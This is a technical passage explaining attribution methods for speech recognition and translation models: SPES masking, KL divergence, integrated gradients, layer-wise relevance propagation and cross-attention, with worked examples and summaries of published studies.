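Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *SPES*, built this separation into a masking algorithm:

1. Divide the spectrogram into patches with SLIC, a clustering algorithm from image processing that groups neighbouring points of similar energy. Do this at three scales, with 400, 500 and 600 patches per second of audio. A patch then contains about 13 to 20 of the 8,000 points in each second.
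2. Hide each patch with probability 0.5 by setting its points to zero. The software normalises each recording first, so zero is the mean energy.
3. Run the model with the original preceding tokens and measure how far its output distribution moves. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a total of 20,000 masks.
4. Score each point by the average movement over the masks that hid it.
5. Score the preceding tokens in the same way, with the audio intact. Use 2,000 masks, each of which replaces a token's vector with zeros with probability 0.4.
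6. Normalise the two maps.

For recordings longer than 7.5 seconds, SPES stops adding patches, because more patches would require more masks to explore their combinations.

The measure in step 3 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p(v) is the probability of token v with the full audio and q(v) is its probability with the masked audio, then

KL(p, q) = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the only options are "fine", "five" and "find", with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a mask changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The probability of "fine" has not moved, so a score based on it alone would be zero. The divergence is 0.5 · ln 1 + 0.4 · ln 4 + 0.1 · ln 0.25 ≈ 0.42. Fucci and colleagues want to capture such changes because transcription software often keeps several candidate transcripts open and does not always end up with the likeliest token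 at each step. The drawback is that a region can score highly for "fine" when it only helps the model choose between "five" and "find".

Step 4 is easiest to follow with three patches and four masks (invented numbers):

| Mask | Hidden patches | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 0.9 |
| 2 | A and C | 0.7 |
| 3 | B and C | 0.2 |
| 4 | B | 0.1 |

Patch A scores (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.80, patch B scores (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.40, and patch C scores (0.7 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.45. B gets 0.40 even though hiding it alone moved the output by only 0.1, because one of its masks also hid A. Over 20,000 masks, A is hidden about equally often with every other patch, which raises all their scores by a similar amount. A patch that has no effect on the output therefore scores about the average divergence of all masks, which can be well above zero, so only differences between raw scores are meaningful.

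Hiding half the patches at a time also deals with redundant cues. If either of two sounds is enough to produce a token, both get credit because about a quarter of the masks hide them together.

### Removing the top-ranked regions

To test the audio maps, Fucci and colleagues averaged the maps of all tokens in a sentence, blanked the highest-scoring points in steps of 5%, and measured the word error rate at each step. If a map ranks the right regions first, errors rise quickly and the area under the error-rate curve is large. The recogniser was a 113-million-parameter model with a word error rate of 10.8% on the intact test recordings, which were TED talks.

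| Method | Masks | Area under the word-error curve (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SPES | 20,000 | 92.5 |
| SPES with one scale of patches | 20,000 | 92.2 |
| SPES with a regular grid of patches | 20,000 | 90.7 |
| SPES with the change in the token's probability | 20,000 | 87.4 |
| Feature-wise masking (single points) | 20,000 | 71.4 |
| SPES with much larger patches | 1,000 | 79.7 |
| SPES with its usual patches | 1,000 | 75.2 |
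| Bubble Noise | 1,000 | 65.0 |

The main comparison, 92.5 for SPES against 65.0 for Bubble Noise, overstates SPES's advantage because Bubble Noise, which is slower, used only a twentieth as many masks. With 1,000 masks each, SPES still leads by 10 to 15 points, so roughly half of its original lead came from the extra masks.

When design choices were removed one at a time, removing the divergence lowered the score most, by about five points. Replacing the clustered patches with a regular grid lowered it by less than two. Masking points individually scores only 71.4, so most of the benefit seems to come from masking neighbouring points together, whatever the patch's exact shape. An analyst could probably use plain rectangles with little loss in score.

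Because the test averages over the tokens of a sentence, it would not detect a swap between the maps for "next" and "step". It also removes only audio, so it barely tests the scores for preceding text. In a validation run on 130 utterances, changing the probability of hiding a token from 0.1 to 0.9 moved the result by less than 0.1 points. The same run supported masking audio and text separately, which scored 94.5, compared with at most 83.7 for masking both at once. Fucci and colleagues attribute the difference to the small number of preceding tokens, which are hidden so often that they blur the audio map.

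### Why one word and not another

The divergence measures every change in a prediction. *The Unheard Alternative* adapts SPES to isolate the choice between two words and tests it on speech translation. To translate "I am curious" into Italian, a model must choose between the feminine "curiosa" and the masculine "curioso", and the speaker's voice may be its only cue.

The usual contrastive score takes the fall in the probability of the chosen word and subtracts the fall in the probability of the alternative. The paper replaces it with a relative score, the change in p(chosen) / (p(chosen) + p(alternative)). An invented example shows why:

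| Audio | p(curiosa) | p(curioso) | Difference score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recording | 0.90 | 0.01 | | |
| Mask 1 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.445 | 0 |
| Mask 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

Mask 1 makes both forms half as likely, so it hides information about the word "curious" but not about gender. The difference score still ranks it first. In the English-to-French experiments, maps based on the difference score correlated at 0.93 with non-contrastive maps, compared with 0.33 for maps based on the relative score.

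Masking the top 5% of points in the relative maps changed more than 70% of feminine words to masculine, counting only outputs that still contained one of the two forms. Changes from masculine to feminine levelled off at around 30%. The researchers suspect that the model uses masculine forms by default, in which case there may be no audio cue for the masculine to remove. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) applies the same method to speaker gender and gives an example in which masking the top 2% of points changed the form.

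### Words, punctuation and "years"

The audio maps that SPES produces for transcription mostly highlight what a phonetician would expect. Average relevance was significantly higher inside a word's boundaries than outside them, though with this much data even a slight difference would be significant. Comparing "so" and "no" is more informative because the words differ only in their first sound. The maps for both words had peaks near 500 and 1,200 Hz, where their shared vowel has much of its energy. The map for "so" also showed high relevance above 4,000 Hz, where the hiss of /s/ is strongest, and the map for "no" had a peak around 300 Hz, which matches the low murmur of /n/.

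Some maps had no clear peak. Fucci and colleagues measured how concentrated the maps were for each token that occurred more than 100 times. Full words generally had the most concentrated maps, while punctuation marks, the end-of-text marker and "years" had the most diffuse. The researchers suggest that the model predicts "years" largely from a number it has just written. This is plausible, since a token that barely depends on the audio would have a map made up mostly of random variation. But a diffuse map can also mean that the evidence is spread out, as the rising intonation of a question might be for a question mark.

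Among the preceding tokens, the one just before the predicted token tended to score highest, followed by the marker that starts the text. A token further back scored highest for 40.5% of closing brackets, where it was usually the opening bracket, and for 29.1% of question marks, where it was often "what". The start marker's high scores are harder to interpret. It carries no words, so relevance for preceding text does not always reflect the meaning of that text. Fucci and colleagues connect these scores to research suggesting that language models use the first position as an anchor.

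### Comparing audio with preceding text

The last step of SPES scales a token's audio and text maps together, so that the lowest score across both becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Fucci and colleagues say the result reflects the relative importance of the two. This can make it seem that comparing the maps shows whether the model relied on the audio or the text for a given token.

I don't think this follows, because SPES first subtracts each map's mean and divides by its standard deviation, separately for audio and text.

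Normalisation removes any difference in size between the audio and text scores. Suppose hiding four regions of audio gives raw scores of 1, 1, 1 and 5, and hiding four preceding tokens gives 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.05. The text affected the output a hundredth as much as the audio, but after normalisation both maps become 0, 0, 0 and 1.

In real maps, the top score comes from the map whose highest point stands out most from the rest of that map. With ten preceding tokens, no token can be more than three standard deviations above the mean, but a point in the audio map, which has thousands of points, can be much further above its mean. The audio therefore has an advantage early in a sentence that does not come from the model.

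The normalised maps support statements such as "within the audio, this region mattered most" or "among the preceding tokens, the opening bracket mattered most". Comparing audio with text requires the raw divergences, and even these depend on how much of each the analyst hides. *Listening or Reading?* (2025), a study of speech translation, instead adds up token contributions for the speech, its transcript and the translation so far, then scales the three totals to sum to 1. The scaled totals are actual shares, although a total can also grow with the number of tokens it includes.

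High relevance for preceding text doesn't show that the recording was unimportant. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, calls the equivalent mistake with written prompts the "self-attribution fallacy". In an experiment with 120 questions, a language model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the relevance and the question received 25%. Those figures measure influence on the next token given the text so far, not how the question shaped the answer as a whole. In transcription, the token "I'm" may strongly support "fine", but the model probably wrote "I'm" because of the audio.

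### Which acoustic cues a recogniser uses

In *Echoes of Phonetics*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) applied SPES to many more sounds. They used a 113-million-parameter recogniser and 450 sentences from TIMIT, each read by seven speakers. Of the 3,150 recordings, they kept the 2,191 that the model transcribed without error. For each word, they marked the top 3% of spectrogram points as relevant, then used TIMIT's hand-marked boundaries to find which of those points fell within each speech sound.

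Their first measure was time coverage, the share of a sound's frames that contain at least one relevant point. It was close to 100% for vowels. Among fricatives, which speakers make by forcing air through a narrow gap, sharp hisses such as /s/ and "sh" had higher coverage than softer sounds such as /f/. Plosives such as /t/ consist of a closure, when the mouth blocks the air, and a release. Median coverage was 100% for the release and lower for the closure, which is often silent.

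The second measure, spectral match, is how often a known acoustic landmark falls on a relevant point. For vowels, the landmarks are the formants, the resonant frequencies of the vocal tract. The first two formants do the most to distinguish one vowel from another. For other sounds, the landmark is the frequency with the most energy.

| Landmark | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Vowels, first formant | 71.4% | 64.8% |
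| Vowels, second formant | 73.7% | 72.4% |
| Vowels, third formant | 46.5% | 47.2% |
| Vowels, fourth formant | 28.9% | 29.1% |
| "sh" | 76.4% | 75.1% |
| /s/ | 48.5% | 54.5% |
| /f/ | 20.3% | 8.4% |
| /t/ release | 72.5% | 78.7% |
| /p/ release | 22.1% | 22.0% |

The recogniser thus appears to use the cues that matter most to human listeners, at least where a sound has a well-defined peak. Fucci and colleagues suggest that it relies on other cues for /f/ and /p/, whose energy is more spread out or brief. They also ask whether the weaker match for women's first formants is related to gender gaps in recognition accuracy, but they cannot determine this from their data.

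The masking method may account for part of this pattern. SPES fills hidden patches with mean energy, so hiding a strong formant changes the input a lot, while hiding a faint hiss near the mean changes it very little. Loud, distinct cues would then score higher than faint ones even if the model used both equally. Filling a silence with mean energy is also a large change, yet plosive closures still had lower coverage than releases, so this objection applies less to them. The study includes only correct transcripts, so it does not show which cues the model uses when it makes mistakes.

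### Larger models

Running a model 20,000 times per recording takes a lot of compute, which is partly why Fucci and colleagues chose a small recogniser. Work on larger models in 2026 uses far fewer masks. In *Listening with Attention*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) map each token to frames in Whisper large-v3 and the 2.5-billion-parameter Canary-Qwen. They derive their scores mainly from attention weights and use masking as a baseline.

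In *What Did the MLLM Hear?*, Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026) explain the captions that eight audio language models write for everyday sounds. They remove one of ten frequency bands at a time from the whole recording, keeping the prompt and preceding tokens fixed, which takes only ten masked runs. They then take timing scores from the model's internal activations and multiply them by the frequency scores to produce a map. This shortcut assumes that the same frequencies matter throughout. For a word like "so", which starts with a high hiss and continues with a low vowel, the map would also highlight low frequencies during the hiss and high ones during the vowel.

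When Cascone and colleagues deleted the regions that their maps identified for a sound, the average log-probability of that sound's tokens fell by 0.925, compared with 0.562 for the tokens of other sounds in the caption. The probability of the target tokens thus fell to about 40% of its original value, and that of the others to about 57%. The maps are therefore somewhat specific to each sound, but the deletions also made the other sounds' tokens considerably less likely.

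In *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure how much each transcribed word depends on its own stretch of audio, rather than producing a detailed map. They locate the word's audio by forced alignment, replace it with silence, and give the model the correct preceding text. The score is the factor by which the word's probability falls, averaged over its tokens if it has several. For example, if the probability of "fine" drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is 3. An analyst can compare the sizes of these scores between words, which normalised SPES scores do not allow.

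Sailor and colleagues tested six models with 1.5 to 24.3 billion parameters, from Whisper to Voxtral Small, on talks, meetings and audiobooks. Depending on the model, 33% to 49% of correctly transcribed single words had a factor of 2 or less. To check whether the score predicts behaviour, they also let the models transcribe the edited recordings freely. Among the 20% of targets with the lowest scores, 76% to 83% still appeared in the transcript, compared with about 1% among the 20% with the highest scores.

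A model's accuracy did not predict how strongly its words depended on their own audio. Granite Speech had the lowest average word error rate, 5.2%, yet 44% of its correct words depended only weakly on their audio. Model size had no obvious effect either. The share was 36% for Whisper and 38% for Voxtral Small, which is 16 times larger.

Sailor and colleagues point out that a low factor does not prove that the model guessed the word from the preceding text. Neighbouring sounds carry traces of the missing word, and a slightly inaccurate alignment can leave part of it audible. To tell these explanations apart, an analyst could widen the silence by a few frames on each side and, in a separate run, mask the preceding tokens.

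## Gradients and relevance propagation

Masking takes at least one run of the model for each piece of audio it scores. An analyst who has the model's weights, the numbers set in training, can score all the pieces with one backward pass. In this pass, the software used to train the model works back from the output to the input through the network's chain of simple operations, computing how a small change in each input number would change the output.

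### The plain gradient

The gradient of an output F with respect to an input value xᵢ, written ∂F/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which F changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs stay the same. A map of gradients, or of their sizes, is called a saliency map. Gradients measure sensitivity rather than contribution, so many researchers multiply each gradient by its input value. For F = 3a + 2b at a = 1 and b = 4, the gradients are 3 and 2, but gradient times input gives 3 and 8, which are the two terms of the sum.

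This works less well when the output levels off. Suppose a and b are the strengths of the two shouts in "Get out", and the anger score is F = min(1, a + b). At a = b = 1 the sum is 2, so a small change in either shout doesn't change F. Both gradients are therefore 0, and so are both products with the input and both leave-one-out scores. The probability of a very confident classifier is similarly flat near 1, which is another reason to explain the logit instead.

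Plain gradients can still locate words in a transcript fairly well. Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2026), in *Gradient-Based Speech-to-Text Alignment for Any ASR Model*, took the gradient of each token's log-probability, with the preceding text fixed, and measured its size in every input frame. A search then found the word boundaries that best fitted these sizes. They tested sixteen models and compared the results with each model's own timing, which comes from its frame labels or its attention weights. These are the average boundary errors on TIMIT for five of the models:

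| Model | Gradients | Model's own timing |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 55 ms | 42 ms |
| Voxtral | 77 ms | 53 ms |
| Canary-Qwen | 90 ms | 131 ms |
| OWLS-1B | 153 ms | 35 ms |
| FastConformer CTC (streaming) | 127 ms | 357 ms |

The last row shows why it can matter whether scores refer to the input or to encoder frames. A streaming recogniser, which transcribes while the speaker is still talking, produces its labels late. On spontaneous speech, FastConformer's labels placed the start of a word 415 milliseconds late on average, which is longer than most words, while the gradients placed it 62 milliseconds early. For OWLS-1B, however, the gradients did much worse than attention, so they need to be checked on each new model.

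Zeyer and colleagues also found that gradients respond spuriously in silent frames, so they weighted the scores by loudness. This weighting makes sense for finding words, but someone who suspects that a model relies on silence should leave it out, because it would hide that reliance.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with flat regions by averaging gradients along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

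IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the path covered. For min(1, a + b) with a reference of zero, both inputs equal α along the path, so F = min(1, 2α). Each gradient is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance from the reference, 1 − 0, gives each shout a score of 0.5.

The two scores add up to 1, the difference between F at the input and F at the reference. This property, called completeness, holds for any input and reference. Shapley values have it too, and they also give 0.5 each here, but the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(a, b) at a = 1 and b = 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to a, which is always the smaller value along the path, while Shapley values split it equally.

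Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced steps. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps to come within 5% of the integral, and 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the output difference and adding steps if they don't.

This check is especially useful for waveforms. If the reference is silence, x′ is all zeros, and the path is the same recording at increasing volume. A model that first normalises loudness gives nearly the same output at any volume above silence, so almost all of the change in output happens at the very start of the path, where fifty evenly spaced steps could miss it.

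A silent reference also gives a completely silent pause no relevance, even if the model depends on the pause. The formula multiplies by xᵢ − xᵢ′, so any sample that equals its reference value gets a score of exactly zero.

Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, explained three detectors of synthetic speech built on WavLM, a pre-trained Transformer encoder. They scored WavLM's internal vectors instead of the waveform. They used a different reference, the average vector of genuine speech, because a vector of zeros might be unlike any the detector received in training. The scores then describe what moves a recording away from average genuine speech. For one detector, AASIST, unusually clean silence often had high scores.

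To test this, Staněk and colleagues replaced the non-speech frames almost entirely with average genuine silence. At its original threshold, AASIST then accepted 99.99% of fake recordings, up from 4.06%. But its equal error rate, measured at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common, rose only from 4.06% to 5.08%. The edit moved nearly all the scores towards "genuine" but left fake and genuine recordings almost as separable as before, so silence affects AASIST's score but is mostly unnecessary for telling the two apart.

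Another result fits Staněk and colleagues' account less well. Annotators had linked the high scores of a second detector, CA-MHFA, to individual speech sounds. Masking the loudest speech frames barely changed its equal error rate, from 5.26% to 5.17%, but raised AASIST's to 17.81%. Staněk and colleagues suggest that AASIST reacted to the edit itself and that CA-MHFA used other sounds instead. Both explanations are possible, but this experiment doesn't confirm the annotators' reading of the maps.

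### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time. Under its conservation rule, the total stays the same in every layer. Each unit divides its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 5, and its inputs are 2 and 1 with weights 3 and 4. The contributions are 6 and 4, so the inputs receive 3 and 2, in proportion. If the second weight is −4, the contributions are 6 and −4, which sum to only 2, and the inputs receive 15 and −10. These scores still add up to 5, but a total close to zero can produce very large scores of opposite sign.

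The common epsilon rule limits the problem by moving the denominator slightly away from zero. With an epsilon of 0.5, chosen to be large for illustration, the inputs receive 12 and −8, and one unit of relevance is lost. Constant terms in the network also absorb some relevance, as Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. The scores therefore only approximately add up to the output.

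Analysts can choose different propagation rules for different layers. *XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification* (2023) combines two rules to absorb weak and contradictory relevance during propagation, which produces sparser maps. A map's sparsity may therefore be partly due to the choice of rules.

Transformers need a further rule because attention multiplies "value" vectors by weights, and the model computes both from the audio. Each new vector is the weighted sum of values from other time steps. One variant, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP gives half to the values and half to the weights, then passes the second half back through the softmax, the function that makes the weights add up to 1. A frame can then receive relevance for its effect on the attention weights as well as for the content it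 supplies. Other methods use the attention weights as scores, sometimes multiplied by their gradients.

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* that the scores from equal splitting can depend on the order in which a network multiplies its inputs, even though the function is the same. For the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the scores are 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies the first two numbers first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it starts with the last two. Integrated gradients from zero gives each number a score of 8 in both cases.

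You et al. also compared the methods' relevance scores with leave-one-out on a text classifier. The average correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. When they removed words in order of relevance, AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP on the same data. Leave-one-out misses redundant cues, so a low correlation with it doesn't prove a method is wrong.

Until recently, LRP software needed special code for each type of model. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) instead define rules for 47 basic operations, which let them pass relevance through Whisper without Whisper-specific code. They measured the quality of the relevance scores only on image and text models, so the quality of the Whisper scores is still unknown.

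Concept relevance propagation changes the backward pass to show what a model detected as well as where. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. They select one or more channels (groups of units that respond to the same feature) in a hidden layer and set the relevance of the layer's other channels to zero, so only relevance that passes through the selected channels reaches the input. If an output of 10 is split into a relevance of 6 for channel A and 4 for channel B, the input map for A adds up to 6.

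In an emotion classifier, one channel might respond to a tense voice and another to a long pause. The channels have no labels, so Achtibat and colleagues interpret each one from the examples where it was most relevant. A channel that responds to several unrelated things would still produce a single relevance map.

### The AudioMNIST study

In *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) extended LRP to speech using AudioMNIST, a collection of 30,000 recordings of spoken English digits by 60 people. They trained networks to recognise either the digit or the speaker's gender from spectrograms or waveforms. For the same spectrogram of a woman saying "zero", the relevance maps for digit and gender highlighted different regions.

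The gender maps concentrated on low frequencies, which suggested that the network used pitch and its lowest harmonics (multiples of the pitch frequency). Becker and colleagues tested this by stretching or compressing the frequency axis so that men's pitch approximately matched women's and vice versa. Accuracy fell from 95.9% to 20.3%, so the network usually chose the opposite gender. The drop is strong evidence that the network depends on where energy lies along the frequency axis. However, rescaling also moves the resonances of the vocal tract, which differ between men and women too, so the test doesn't isolate pitch.

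For the waveform networks, they set samples to zero and measured the loss of accuracy. Zeroing 1% of each signal, about 80 samples, reduced digit accuracy from 92.5% to 92% when they picked samples at random, to 85% when they picked the loudest, and to 77% when they picked those with the highest relevance. The loudest samples are a fairer baseline than random ones, because LRP multiplies by the input and so favours large values. Against that baseline, LRP's advantage is 8 points rather than 15.

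Becker and colleagues found it hard to connect the digit maps to speech sounds. Their waveform maps have 8,000 scores per recording, and an analyst has to combine the scores before reading them.

### From sample scores to frame scores

At 16 kHz, a 20-millisecond frame contains 320 samples, and the analyst has to reduce their scores to one number. The choice can reverse a ranking, as two shortened frames show:

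| Frame score | Frame A: +0.4, −0.4 | Frame B: +0.1, +0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0 | 0.1 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The sum of a frame's sample scores estimates the frame's net effect on the output and preserves completeness. The average gives the net effect per sample, which matters when segments differ in length. Absolute values measure the amount of relevance in either direction, so they can't show whether the frame supported the label. They also make noise look relevant, because 320 random scores that nearly cancel when summed still have a large total magnitude.

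Published studies differ in whether they keep the sign of the scores. Shen and colleagues summed the signed scores in each frame and averaged them over each word. Zeyer and colleagues used the size of the gradient, which ignores sign. For Whisper-base, using a signed sum instead raised the boundary error from 75 to 110 milliseconds, although it also required different search settings. Multiplying the gradient by the input before taking its size raised the error only from 75 to 76 milliseconds.

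Dumpis and Virtanen (2026), in *Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier*, averaged absolute attribution values over 100-millisecond windows. The classifier had learned only which household sounds occurred in a clip, not when. The highest-scoring window still fell within the right sound 82.6% of the time, compared with 28.3% for random scores. The classifier was very accurate for speech, but the high-scoring windows overlapped poorly with the actual speech. Dumpis and Virtanen point out that this classifier keeps only the strongest evidence over time. An attribution map that covers only part of a sound may therefore be correct.

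### Spectrogram scores for a waveform model

An analyst can also score frequencies for a model that takes a waveform as input. The analyst converts the recording to a spectrogram and adds an inverse Fourier transform before the model to turn the spectrogram back into the same waveform. The model's output is unchanged, but the backward pass now continues through the transform to score the spectrogram.

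*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) applies LRP with a virtual inspection layer to a waveform network that classifies speakers as male or female. In one example, relevance over time was spread across all the loud parts of the recording and explained little. Relevance by frequency peaked between 180 and 200 Hz and at the harmonics, a pattern typical of female voices. The transform to a spectrogram preserves total relevance, but preserves the relevance of each time frame only if the windows don't overlap. With ordinary overlapping windows, adding up the relevance in a spectrogram column doesn't give the same frame score as adding up the relevance of the samples.

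A spectrogram of energies also lacks phase, the timing of each frequency's cycles, which the inverse transform requires. Mancini, Paissan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Explainability Methods in Parkinson's Detection from Speech*, reused the phase of the original recording, so their maps leave out any information the model takes from phase. They compared six gradient-based methods on HuBERT, a Transformer similar to wav2vec 2.0. Integrated gradients did best on four of the seven measures, but the researchers found the maps hard for people to interpret.

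### Comparison with masking

| Method | Passes per output, 49 frames | Requires weights | Reference input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 50 runs | No | Chosen by the analyst |
| Plain gradient | 1 run, 1 backward pass | Yes | None |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 of each | Yes | Chosen by the analyst |
| LRP | 1 run, 1 backward pass | Yes | Usually zero, built into the rule |

For a single label, gradients and LRP need far less computation than masking. The advantage shrinks for transcripts because each token needs its own backward pass, whereas one masked recording can be used for every token. Integrated gradients with 50 steps needs 500 backward passes for ten tokens, while leave-one-out needs 50 passes for one second of audio.

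Plain gradients need no reference input, but they describe only the effect of tiny changes to the recording and can vary erratically between neighbouring samples. Masking tests a change large enough to hear, but it can give the model an unnatural recording. If the model's weights are available, it makes sense to use a gradient or LRP map to find candidate frames in a long recording, then mask those frames to measure their effect. The analyst should also mask some low-scoring frames, because audio that matters can receive zero relevance when the model's output is flat or the reference is silent.

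## Reading attention weights as relevance

Many speech models already compute something that looks like an attribution. Each time a decoder outputs a token, it gives every encoder frame a weight, and an analyst can save these weights with little extra computation. If they measured relevance, they would be a much faster alternative to masking methods. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, a 125-million-parameter model transcribed a test set in about two and a half minutes, whereas the masking method SPES took about 27 hours.

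### Where the weights come from

A decoder gets its information about the recording through cross-attention. For each token, it computes a query vector q and compares it with a key vector kₜ from each encoder frame. A softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and the decoder receives the weighted sum of the frames' value vectors vₜ:

aₜ = exp(q · kₜ / √d) / Σₛ exp(q · kₛ / √d)

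c = Σ aₜvₜ

Here d is the length of q and kₜ. Every decoder layer repeats this calculation in several attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Whisper medium has 24 decoder layers with 16 heads each, so it produces 384 sets of weights per token. The analyst has to choose which to plot or how to average them.

Emotion classifiers often use attentive pooling, which produces one set of weights for the whole utterance. A small learned network scores each encoder frame hₜ, a softmax turns the scores into weights αₜ, and the classifier receives the weighted average Σ αₜhₜ. *Attentive Statistics Pooling for Deep Speaker Embedding* (2018) used such weights in speaker recognition to emphasize the most distinctive frames. Researchers now commonly plot these weights as explanations. For example, *Explainable Lightweight Compact Deep Models for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) describes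 the frames with the highest weights as those that "contribute most strongly to the final prediction".

This doesn't follow even in the simplest case, where the weighted average goes straight into a linear layer. A frame's contribution is then its weight multiplied by the effect of its vector on the output, as these invented numbers show:

| Frame | Weight | Effect of the frame's vector on the "angry" logit | Contribution |
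|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.20 |

Frame A has most of the weight and the smallest effect. Frame C counts against "angry", but a weight can't be negative, so the attention map shows it as mild support. The weights also add up to 1 however little the audio matters. This is true of a transcription model's cross-attention over the recording even when the model predicts "years" almost entirely from the number before it.

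Attention weights are better evidence of where a word is than of whether the model needed the audio there. Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025), in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, kept the ten heads of Whisper medium with the most concentrated weights and fed the decoder its own transcript letter by letter. On TIMIT, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false word boundaries, was 94.7 with a tolerance of 100 milliseconds and 80.7 with 50 milliseconds. Most of the 384 heads were useless for this purpose. But a head that always marks the position of the current word would give similar maps whether the model needed the audio to identify the word or could have predicted it without the audio.

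### Context mixing

Cross-attention and pooling assign weights to encoder frames, but each frame also holds information from other parts of the recording through what researchers call context mixing. *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models* (Meng, Goldwater and Tang, 2025) measures the extent of this mixing in HuBERT by cutting away the audio around a frame until the frame's vector changes. It estimates that HuBERT uses about two seconds on either side, although the sound at the frame itself has by far the most influence.

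Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, use French spelling to show how this affects an explanation. "Livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same, so a model transcribing "Elle a perdu les livres" ("She lost the books") has to get the plural from "les", which sounds different from the singular "le". The researchers collected 1,000 recordings with such ambiguous words, all of which five models had transcribed correctly.

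One experiment measured how much "les" contributes to the frames of "livres" by setting the value vectors of the "les" frames to zero in one layer and checking how far the vectors at "livres" moved. In a CTC recogniser built on wav2vec 2.0, the contribution was largest in layers 10, 12 and 15. A simple classifier distinguishing singular from plural using only the noun's frames also became much more accurate around layer 10. An attention map that highlights the noun's frames for the written "s" would therefore point to sound in which no "s" is audible, because the evidence for the "s" came from an earlier word.

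When Mohebbi and colleagues silenced "les" in the recording, the wav2vec 2.0 models became much less confident in the correct form. Whisper's confidence barely changed as long as its decoder still received the token "les", but fell sharply when they replaced that token with an unknown one. Whisper thus took the plural mostly from the preceding text, and its encoder mixed much less of "les" into the noun than the wav2vec 2.0 models did. Raw attention weights were nearly uniform and showed neither pattern.

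Training can even reverse the order of the encoder frames. In *The Conformer Encoder May Reverse the Time Dimension*, Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues (2024) trained a Conformer, an encoder that combines attention with convolution, and observed the reversal in 12 of 13 runs that differed only in their random starting point. The reversed models still transcribed speech, but their cross-attention placed the first word at the end of the recording. Gradients with respect to the encoder's input could still be used to locate the words, with an average boundary error of 72 milliseconds, compared with 56 for a model with frames in the normal order. The reversal never occurred when the researchers added a CTC loss, as many developers do, because CTC forces the frames to stay in order. Comparing a few attention maps with a forced alignment is enough to detect the problem.

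### Cross-attention compared with masking

*Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* compares cross-attention with masking in three Conformer-based models of 125, 474 and 878 million parameters. The smallest transcribes English, and the other two transcribe and translate English and Italian. Using speeches from the European Parliament, the researchers computed two reference maps for every token. For the input map, they ran SPES on the spectrogram and kept only the highest score in each 40-millisecond step. For the encoder map, they set random encoder frames to zero. This map scores the same vectors to which cross-attention assigns weights, so it avoids the effect of context mixing in the encoder.

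These are the Pearson correlations between the reference maps and cross-attention averaged over all heads and layers:

| Model and task | Input map | Encoder map |
|---|---|---|
| 125M, English transcription | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 474M, English transcription | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 878M, English transcription | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 474M, Italian transcription | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 878M, Italian transcription | 0.54 | 0.57 |
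| 474M, English to Italian | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 878M, English to Italian | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| 474M, Italian to English | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 878M, Italian to English | 0.49 | 0.63 |

The researchers conclude that cross-attention captures about 50% of input relevance and, at best, 52% to 75% of encoder relevance. These figures are correlation coefficients written as percentages, and a correlation of 0.5 does not mean that attention accounts for half of the relevance.

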